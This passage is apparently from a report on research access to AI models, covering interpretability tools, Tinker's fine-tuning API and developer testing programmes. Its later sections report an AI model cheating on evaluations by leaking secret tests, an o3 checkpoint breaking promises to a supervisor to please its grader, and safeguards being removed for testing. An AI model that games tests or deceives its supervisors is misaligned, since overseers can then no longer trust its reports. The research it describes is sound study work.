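For their main speed test, the developers used OPT-30B, which fits on a single GPU, to generate 1,000 completions of prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and extracted every token's activations at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight available at the time (0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

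They ran every test on Isambard, the British computing cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, and they warn that this may favour their tool. They did not test NNsight's remote service. In a provisional test, a revision of NNsight then in preparation matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so vLLM-Lens's 10.6-fold advantage over it is out of date. The advantage over Transformers will probably last longer, because it comes largely from vLLM itself.

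The developers also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, took 4 minutes 26 seconds on four machines with four H100 GPUs each. GLM-5 took 5 minutes 43 seconds on five such machines, and Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two GPUs. NNsight ran out of memory in the multi-machine runs, so they could not compare it there. These results matter more than the speed ratios because they bring interpretability to open-weight models well beyond the Llama 3.1 generation that NDIF mainly hosts. A group still needs sixteen H100s, or a host that has them, to run the probes on Kimi K2.5.

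vLLM-Lens gives access only to the residual stream. Researchers who want attention scores or activations from inside a feed-forward block have to edit its source code. It also cannot supply gradients, because a serving engine runs only the forward pass.

### OrigaMI's small language

Blum and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel, looked for a fixed set of operations that would cover more of what researchers do. They surveyed 20 published methods for reading or steering activations, including hallucination detectors, toxicity detectors and vectors that make a model refuse a request. Four choices were enough to describe how each method connects to a model:

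- whether it reads a value, changes it, or changes it only under a condition
- what the condition is, for instance a certain token or a pattern in the activations
- which part of a layer it works on
- which layers it covers

They say eight access points within a layer are enough for all 20 methods, but their appendix lists nine. The nine include the attention scores and, in models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, the routing scores.

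OrigaMI, a system built on vLLM, has a small language for specifying how to read and change activations. One example makes a model refuse certain requests. Just after the feed-forward block of layer 12, OrigaMI compares the activation's direction with that of a condition vector, such as one associated with harmful requests. If the similarity exceeds a threshold *θ*, it adds a refusal vector at the same point in layers 15 to 23. The declaration takes eight short lines, and the person who writes it doesn't have to handle batches or GPU memory. A compiler translates the declaration into GPU operations, drawing on a library of 15 ready-made ones, and inserts them into the model's code before vLLM records its CUDA graphs, so they run whenever vLLM replays those graphs. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a monitoring system that captures activations in the same way.

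The compiler rejects a declaration that names an unknown operation or a part the model does not have. It also rejects a condition that depends on the layer it is meant to change or a later one. To keep one user's methods from being applied to another user's requests, OrigaMI stores one bit for every pair of request and installed method, and each operation checks these bits to decide which rows of the batch to act on.

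Blum and colleagues wrote a variant of FlashAttention called FlashInspect, which keeps only attention scores above a threshold *τ*. The scores each token assigns add up to 1, so at most 1/*τ* scores per token can exceed the threshold. With *τ* = 0.1, that is at most 10 scores per token, so a head processing a 16,000-token prompt keeps at most 160,000 scores instead of 256 million.

FlashAttention can compute the final scores only at the end, after it has discarded the blocks. FlashInspect therefore compares each score with the running total and keeps it if its share is above a threshold. Because the total can only grow, a token's share can only shrink, so FlashInspect never discards a score that would be above the threshold at the end. A final step removes the scores that have since fallen below it. On Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000-token inputs, this reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9%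 for recomputing the scores separately.

### What OrigaMI costs

Blum and colleagues tested nine methods on models with 8 to 123 billion weights, sending 250 prompts as fast as the engine would accept them. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. Running six methods at once reduced throughput by 9.7%, and speed returned to normal without a restart once the operator switched all six off. Where no published steering vector existed, they used random ones, which are adequate for measuring speed but do not show that the steering works.

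Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into thousands of features that are easier to interpret, slowed the engine much more. Running them on five layers cut throughput by up to 29.9%, partly because they took up memory that the engine would otherwise have used to serve more requests.

Blum and colleagues found that steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the average time between tokens by 1.2% with OrigaMI and by 154% with NNsight, compared with vLLM running CUDA graphs. CUDA graphs avoid launching operations one by one, which takes a large share of the total time on a small model. The provisional test in which NNsight matched vLLM-Lens measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in batch jobs on an H100, saving one activation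 per layer with NNsight added between 21% and 57% overhead compared with Hugging Face Transformers alone. Each of these teams was also promoting its own tool.

An experiment that takes two and a half times as long is an inconvenience on a copy of the model reserved for researchers, but it would be unacceptable on machines that also serve paying customers. OrigaMI's low overhead could make research on those shared machines feasible.

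### vLLM Hook and vLLM's own feature

IBM's vLLM Hook reads or steers the layers or attention heads specified in a configuration file. Yu and colleagues tested an early version that read every layer. Even at one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 for vLLM alone, because the engine paused at each hook to copy data and could not use CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign, released in November, that records the reading and steering operations in the CUDA graphs by default. The redesign works around FlashAttention by saving the *Q* and *K* values of selected heads and calculating their attention scores afterwards.

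vLLM can also save activations without a plugin, but the operator chooses the layers when starting the server, and the results go into files. vLLM's developers give the reason for using files: four layers of Qwen3-8B for a text of 8,000 tokens come to 268 megabytes, too much to send back in a normal response. Eight such requests would nearly exhaust the 2.2 gigabytes a day that would stretch the theft of an 810-gigabyte model over a year.

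Extracting activations can slow the engine severely even before any data leaves the building. Yu and colleagues built a tool that copies activations out in the background, so that the model rarely has to wait. Copying a small selection of activations slowed prompt processing by 13 to 32%. When the tool copied all 325 available values, including attention patterns, the link between the GPU and main memory could not keep up, and the overhead rose above 570%.

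### A fixed menu or the researcher's own code

These tools differ in how much researchers can say about what should happen inside the model.

| Tool | What the researcher submits | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Layer numbers and steering vectors | Residual stream |
| vLLM Hook | Configuration file | Activations, *Q* and *K* values, steering |
| OrigaMI | Declaration in a small language | Nine parts of a layer, with conditions |
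| NNsight | Python code | Any internal value |

A fixed menu is easier to make fast, because the engine's programmers know every operation in advance and can build it into the recorded graph. It is also easier to police, because a host can read a vLLM-Lens request before running it, calculate how many bytes it will return, and refuse certain layers or cap the number of tokens. The host can also offer finished results instead of raw data. OrigaMI keeps activations on the GPU and passes on only what a method produces, such as a probe's score, which takes a few bytes.

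A fixed set of operations restricts research that nobody anticipated. NNsight users can apply a model's final layer to the output of a middle one to see which word the model would predict at that point, or write a loop that chooses its next intervention from the last result. With its standard backend, they can also compute gradients. With a fixed set, researchers have to wait for the host to add each of these. OrigaMI covers all 20 methods in its survey partly because Blum and colleagues designed it around them, and a new method might need an access point that it lacks.

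To ease this limit, OrigaMI lets developers register their own GPU operations, but that brings back the problem of running outside code. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check these operations for safety or strictly separate the memory of different methods. A host with secret weights would have to disable the option or review each submission by hand. A reasonable compromise would be to offer a menu of operations for everyday work and review custom code for the rest, which is close to Shevlane's original proposal.

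A host could expose any of these tools to outsiders, but none is an access programme, and their published tests all use open-weight models. Closed-model developers run similar software for themselves. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini, and Anthropic's trials of probes on its customers' traffic. No closed-model developer appears to offer outside researchers a general service for reading or steering activations. Google and Anthropic have evidently solved much of the engineering for their own use. Before giving outsiders access, they would still have to decide which activations a researcher may take away.

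## Tinker: writing a training loop that runs on someone else's machines

A serving engine runs only the forward pass, so researchers who want to retrain a model need a different service. Tinker, which Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, lets them write the training program and run it on an ordinary computer while the company's GPUs do the heavy computation. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that OpenAI and others already sold fine-tuning, but their customers uploaded examples and the seller applied its own algorithm. Tinker instead splits training into small operations that researchers can combine as they like. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* reports that early users came from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, and that their projects ranged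 from theorem proving to chemistry.

### The four operations

A researcher installs a Python package and chooses a base model by name. Tinker then creates a LoRA adapter for that model on its servers. The researcher trains the adapter with four operations, which Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* documents in detail.

| Operation | The researcher sends | The host does | The researcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
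| `forward_backward` | Examples as tokens, and a loss function | Runs the model and adds up gradients for the adapter | The loss and the log-probability of each target token |
| `optim_step` | A learning rate and other settings | Updates the adapter using those gradients | A confirmation |
| `sample` | A prompt, a number of answers and a length limit | Generates text with the trained adapter | The generated tokens and their log-probabilities |
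| `save_state` | A name | Stores the adapter as a checkpoint | A path for loading it again |

Computing gradients and updating the adapter are separate calls, so a researcher can add up gradients from several batches before each update. The update rule is always Adam, a standard method that scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. Each call immediately returns a placeholder for its result, so the program can send the next request without waiting.

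Tinker has built-in loss functions for the common training methods, and researchers can also write their own. A custom loss *L* runs on the researcher's computer and takes as input the log-probability *ℓₜ* that the model gave each token. For an adapter weight *θ*, the chain rule gives ∂*L*/∂*θ* = Σₜ (∂*L*/∂*ℓₜ*)(∂*ℓₜ*/∂*θ*). The researcher's computer can compute the first factor, one number per token, and the host can compute the second. This avoids the main security problem with NNsight's current design, because the host never has to run a stranger's code.

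Much less data leaves the host, too. The log-probabilities for a 2,000-token answer take up 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. The output of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B for the same answer would take up 66 megabytes.

The training loop, scoring code and evaluation stay on the researcher's computer, which doesn't need a GPU, but training examples and prompts go to the host. An evaluator can keep an answer key private during reinforcement learning, because the host needs only a score for each answer. Supervised training requires sending the correct answers. Thinking Machines promises in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that customers own their content and that the company never trains on it, but evaluators can't check whether it keeps this promise.

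### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W′* = *W* + *γBA*, where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is *m* × *n*, then *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, so *BA* has the same shape as *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect on the model.

The researcher chooses *r*, called the rank. *W* contains *mn* numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain *r*(*m* + *n*). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 32 gives 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 1.6% as many.

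Adapters let many users share one base model. An adapted layer's output for an input *x* is *Wx* + *γB*(*Ax*), and *Wx*, which takes most of the computation, uses the same matrix *W* for every user. The host can therefore multiply many users' inputs by *W* in one batch and then add each user's small correction, *γB*(*Ax*). Moritz and Griggs (2025) describe the result as an inference system that also supports backward passes.

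Sharing also saves a lot of memory. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a figure of 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama 3.1 8B at a rank of 256, which implies about 88 million at a rank of 32, or 175 megabytes at two bytes each. A hundred users' adapters would add 17.5 gigabytes to the 16-gigabyte base model, while a hundred separate copies of the model would take up 1,600 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning would need still more memory, because the host must store gradients and Adam's running averages for every weight, often at higher precision. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the model.

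LoRA also takes less computation. In ordinary training, the backward pass through a matrix takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and half of the backward pass goes to computing the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips that half because *W* is frozen, so the two passes together take about two thirds as much computation.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

An adapter would be a poor elicitation tool if it regularly fell short of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every condition. In supervised training on a public instruction-following dataset and a public reasoning dataset, high-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss.

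In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to reinforcement learning supplying very little information. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, marked right or wrong, provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights to store them in.

The match broke down under several conditions:

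- When the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, training became less efficient. Low-rank adapters reached this point first.
- With large batches, LoRA sometimes fell behind full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.
- Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward blocks, even with about the same number of trainable weights.

The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. An evaluator who copied the settings from a paper on full fine-tuning could therefore undertrain the model and underestimate what it can do.

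Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it had a reason to hope for this result. But the company's account of the failures is specific enough to be useful, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating the experiments with free software. The reinforcement learning tests used models with 8 billion weights and covered only mathematics, so they are weaker evidence about a model with trillions of weights working on long tasks. LoRA is probably adequate for elicitation from a few hundred or thousand examples. It would be a worse guide to what a well-funded group could achieve by training stolen weights on a huge specialist library, because adapters run out of capacity on that much data.

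### An elicitation run, call by call

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well Qwen3.8-27B can repair faulty programs. The evaluator has 500 worked repairs, 1,000 further problems with automatic tests, and 200 problems set aside for the final measurement. The evaluator first calls `sample` on those 200 problems and records the model's score before training.

Supervised training comes next. In slightly simplified code:

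```
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(
    base_model="Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B", rank=32)

for batch in worked_repairs:
    trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
trainer.save_state("after-examples")
```

The cross-entropy loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the worked repair, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. `forward_backward` computes how each adapter weight affects this sum, and `optim_step` adjusts the weights to reduce it. The last line saves a checkpoint to return to if the next stage goes wrong.

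In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own repairs and learns from their test results:

```
for problems in training_batches:
    sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()
    answers = [sampler.sample(p, 8, limits).result()
               for p in problems]
    batch = run_tests_and_compare(answers)
    trainer.forward_backward(batch, "importance_sampling")
    trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
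```

The first line of the loop makes the latest adapter available for sampling, and `sample` then requests eight repairs for each problem. The evaluator's own function, `run_tests_and_compare`, runs the tests locally. It gives each repair 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails, then subtracts the average score for that problem. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each successful repair gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25.

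`forward_backward` computes the gradient of Σₜ (*p*_learner/*p*_sampler) × advantage, with one term for each token. The ratio divides the token's probability under the adapter being trained by its probability when the model generated it, which corrects for any difference between the two. `optim_step` then makes the successful repairs more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The supervised stage comes first because reinforcement learning can't improve the model when all eight answers in a group fail. Their advantages are all zero, so the gradient is zero too. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If training on worked examples raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%.

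After training, the evaluator calls `sample` on the 200 reserved problems again and compares the scores. A higher score doesn't prove that the untrained model already had the ability, because the training may have taught it. The evaluator should also read some of the repairs that passed the tests, since a program can pass without fixing the fault.

The choice of algorithm can substantially change the score. In an example from Thinking Machines, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.9% on tool-use accuracy before training and 63.2% after ordinary supervised training. It scored 70.6% with self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from MIT in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by expert demonstrations. An evaluator limited to a service's standard algorithm would have missed the last 7.4 points.

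Small runs can be quick. Nous Research connected its own reinforcement learning software to Tinker. In its test, the reward levelled off at about 0.9 after two minutes, compared with three minutes for Tinker's standard trainer. The Nous software kept requesting new answers while the training step was still running.

### Models, prices and rules of use

In mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed models with between 4 billion and 2.8 trillion weights, from Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Nvidia, OpenAI and others. The company charges separately for training, generating text and reading prompts. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of the run described above. That cost is for three passes through the worked repairs and 100 reinforcement learning steps of 32 problems each, at 2,000 tokens per example or answer. It excludes prompts,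 which would add a few percent if they were short.

| Model | Total weights | Used per token | Training | Generating | Reading | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.20 | $55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.33 | $83 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | $133 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 4.10 | 5.60 | 0.70 | $509 |
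| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 14.58 | 12.15 | 3.78 | $1,412 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 32.00 | 25.00 | 6.00 | $3,014 |

Total size is a poor guide to price, because several of these models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. An academic budget could cover even the most expensive run, although a serious evaluation would repeat it with different settings. In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered safety researchers grants of up to $50,000 in credits (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The largest grant would pay for about 16 such runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

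Tinker's selection of models changes quickly. It started with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families, and on 12 June 2026 the company retired every Llama model and 11 Qwen models. Researchers who used the retired models can continue elsewhere, because anyone can still download the base weights.

The rules of use depend on the model. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* applies to everything on Tinker. The company's Inkling models are also subject to its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers modified versions and takes precedence over the terms if the two conflict. The policy allows for separate written agreements, and an evaluator planning to train away a model's refusals would be wise to ask for one.

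Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions remained comparable to open-weight models already available. Outside organizations also tested Inkling, but the company describes the fine-tuning study as its own work.

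### What researchers cannot do through Tinker

Tinker has no operation for reading or changing activations. A custom loss receives only log-probabilities, so a researcher cannot train a probe, add a steering vector or penalise a pattern in the activations. The documented calls also do not return gradients for the prompt, which many automated attacks need. Researchers cannot insert code into the forward pass, change the model's architecture or replace Adam with a new optimizer.

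Tinker also lacks full fine-tuning. An early version of Thinking Machines' documentation, *What is Tinker?*, listed it as a planned feature, but the current overview, *Tinker*, describes the service as LoRA only. Redwood Research thinks the interface could easily support full fine-tuning, but the host would lose the savings from batching different users' training runs together.

Researchers can get around some of these limits by downloading their trained adapters. For example, they can load an adapter and its open-weight base model into vLLM-Lens and study how training changed the activations. But they need enough GPUs to run the base model, and researchers often use Tinker because they don't have enough.

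### The same operations on a closed model

None of the four operations requires public weights, and Tinker has already briefly hosted a closed model. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small for fine-tuning while outside safety testing was still under way. Users could train and sample from the model, but *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) states that they could not download checkpoints until the company released the weights. The company has since released them, according to its *What's new*.

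If the model were permanently closed, researchers could not move their work elsewhere. An adapter is of little use without its base model, and the host might refuse to let researchers download the adapter because the shapes of *A* and *B* reveal the sizes of the model's layers. Researchers also could not study the trained model's activations with other tools, and no one could repeat the experiment if the host retired the model.

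Thinking Machines ranks the misuse risk of hosted fine-tuning above that of ordinary use but below that of open weights, because the host can monitor training and, as Shevlane argued, withdraw access. Redwood Research recommends that AI companies use the same design internally. Its informed guess is that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at these companies do so on machines where their programs can access the weights. It argues that most of this work could go through an interface like Tinker, with interpretability as the main exception. Redwood had free early access to Tinker, but its argument is based on the design, which anyone can inspect.

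The harder problem for a closed-model host is that a user could submit training examples that look harmless individually but together train the model to misbehave. Redwood considers it unclear whether a host can detect or prevent this. A host that cannot may prefer to restrict what outsiders train on or which outsiders can train.

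## Developer-hosted research access to closed models

Developers of closed models mostly control outside research by choosing who gets access. Academics can apply for free use of commercially available models, while a small group of evaluators gets versions that are never released to the public. Few outsiders can retrain a closed model, and OpenAI is shutting down the service that let ordinary customers do so.

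### Free credits for public models

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, to study responsible deployment, risk reduction and the effects of AI on society. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that applicants must be affiliated with a university or another research organization and that the credits work only on publicly available models. Anthropic has a similar programme for safety and alignment research, which in May 2025 excluded nonpublic and experimental models. Its separate AI for Science programme offers up to $20,000 a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reports that applicants must pass a biosecurity review and that researchers from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries cannot apply.

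These programmes lower the cost of black-box research but don't let researchers examine the models' internals. In July 2026 OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics, mainly in mathematics and the sciences. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) points out that people who study AI itself want access to the weights and training data instead. OpenAI and Anthropic respond that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse.

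### Base models and early checkpoints

A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that makes it follow some instructions and refuse others. Researchers can compare it with the finished model to see what the later training changed.

OpenAI seems to have shared the base version of GPT-4 quite freely. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a June 2026 forum essay, recalls that outside researchers could get it around 2023 by sending a Slack message, and that most did not bother because the finished model was much more useful. OpenAI also sold access to two small base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to any customer. OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, set 28 September 2026 as their last day.

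Some testers have received checkpoints of unfinished models. More than 100 outside testers of GPT-4o had snapshots from different stages of its training and safety work, according to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For o3, OpenAI gave early checkpoints and the final candidates to the American and British AI institutes and three private evaluators, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* announced a programme through which safety researchers without such a relationship could apply for access to upcoming models.

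### Models with the safeguards off

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer. Developers therefore make helpful-only models, which they train to answer any request, even a harmful one. They can also switch off the separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers.

By default, evaluators get a model that is public or ready for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gives more access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, cybersecurity and biology testers worked with and without safeguards, and several organizations could read the model's unedited reasoning. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain the testers' data, which reduces the risk that test questions end up in later training. It also gave a helpful-only model to biology experts,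 who judged how much it would help a novice compared with an expert.

The UK AI Security Institute got considerably more access when it began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the institute could test the others, and it suspended its usual account bans. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about weekly while OpenAI fixed the problems.

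Vetted customers can sometimes get looser restrictions too. AI CERTs reports that in April 2026 OpenAI gave thousands of vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. A participant in the forum debate knew of no comparable programme for relaxing the safeguards on AI research.

Deeper access comes with less freedom to publish. Outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it has published, even an unreleased model's outputs are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

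### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access through a remote interface to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex, and answered a questionnaire about risks.

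METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

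| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this largely on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities. Testing a model without safeguards removes one source of error, because refusals no longer lower the score, but the score is still unreliable when the model passes tests without doing the work.

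METR also explains that its independence was limited because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Which fine-tuning services remain

OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It closed to organizations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, that date was 23 October 2026. OpenAI gave no reason in its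 notice. One customer, writing in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money.

Amazon still sells training on its closed Nova models. Its cloud division, AWS, launched the service in December 2025 (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can start from a pre-training, mid-training or post-training checkpoint and mix their own data with Amazon's. They can use supervised training or reinforcement learning. As with Tinker, the program that scores the model's answers can run on the customer's side. Amazon must approve each subscription, and subscribers can adjust the content moderation settings on two of the older Nova models, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*.

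A choice of checkpoints would be useful for research. For example, a team could train an early and a late version of Nova on the same data and see which changed more. So far the customers AWS presents are companies such as Reddit, Sony and Siemens, which use the service to build products.

### Retraining o3 at four stages

Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment of that kind on o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, instead of doing what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks high scores behaves the same as one that tries to do the right thing.

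To tell the two apart, the team had to change what the model believed about its grader. Stating the new belief in a prompt was unreliable, because capable models often recognise this as a test. The team therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if a claim were true.

They trained two copies of the model for each comparison. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the opposite. If *R* is the share of programs with list comprehensions, the measure is

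gap = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

The gap is positive if a model follows its grader's preferences and negative if it follows users' preferences. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might act as if users shared it. To average across features, the team converted each rate to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting. Otherwise, a feature that was already very common or very rare would have little room to show a change.

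The team compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law that served as a control. Covering all six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions required 36 trained models for each of the four checkpoints, or 144 in total. Training each model took about 20 million tokens. The same amount of training would cost more than $90,000 at Tinker's November price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tinker would also train only an adapter, whereas the o3 experiments updated all the weights.

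Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

The team then tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a program but can get permission to use it only by promising a supervisor that it never will. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents reversed those preferences, the rate was 9%. For the early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model has an incentive to falsify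 a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read the documents as afterwards, so the results don't show that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to earn a high score.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. They also tested the method on models with known tendencies. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.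 The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and these checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI sold.

Apollo's researchers worked on o3 through a partnership with its developer, OpenAI. They led the project, designed much of it and coordinated the main experiments. Jenny Nitishinskaya led the work at OpenAI and did most of the training. The team used Tinker for the open-weight models. The arrangement resembles Shevlane's original proposal, in which the developer runs an outsider's experiment, except that the developer's staff were also co-authors.

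Other groups can apply the method to open-weight models, but they need OpenAI's help to repeat the o3 result. OpenAI plans to remove even the finished o3 from its interface on 11 December 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's website, argues for auditing checkpoints during training, because a good score on the finished model may only show that the model has learned what graders reward. Apollo and OpenAI are continuing the work.

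### Why developers hesitate to offer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the user does not intend it. Screening the training data does not fully prevent this because, as Redwood Research warned, examples that look harmless individually can be harmful together. In a benign example from the o3 study, training documents described what graders and other authorities prefer. They did not demonstrate the measured behaviour, but they changed how often the model broke a promise. A reviewer who read them one at a time would have struggled to predict that. The host can also test the model after training, but it will find only the problems it thinks to test for.

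Screening also makes safety research harder. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a stolen model could become may need to train the model on material that a good filter blocks. To allow this, the host has to make an exception for people it trusts.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its own staff trained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI says few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments. It changed the final training process in response to some of the assessors' comments and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers can catch a weak method this way, but they depend on the developer to carry out the experiment properly.

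Developers also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, full logs of evaluators' activity, and a single contact person at the company. They think such measures, which other industries already use, can probably keep the risks manageable.

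Well-meaning outsiders can also make mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, meant to run an evaluation offline, but a set-up error let the models go online. A developer that shares a model with weaker safeguards has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its intentions.

### The debate over insiders and outsiders

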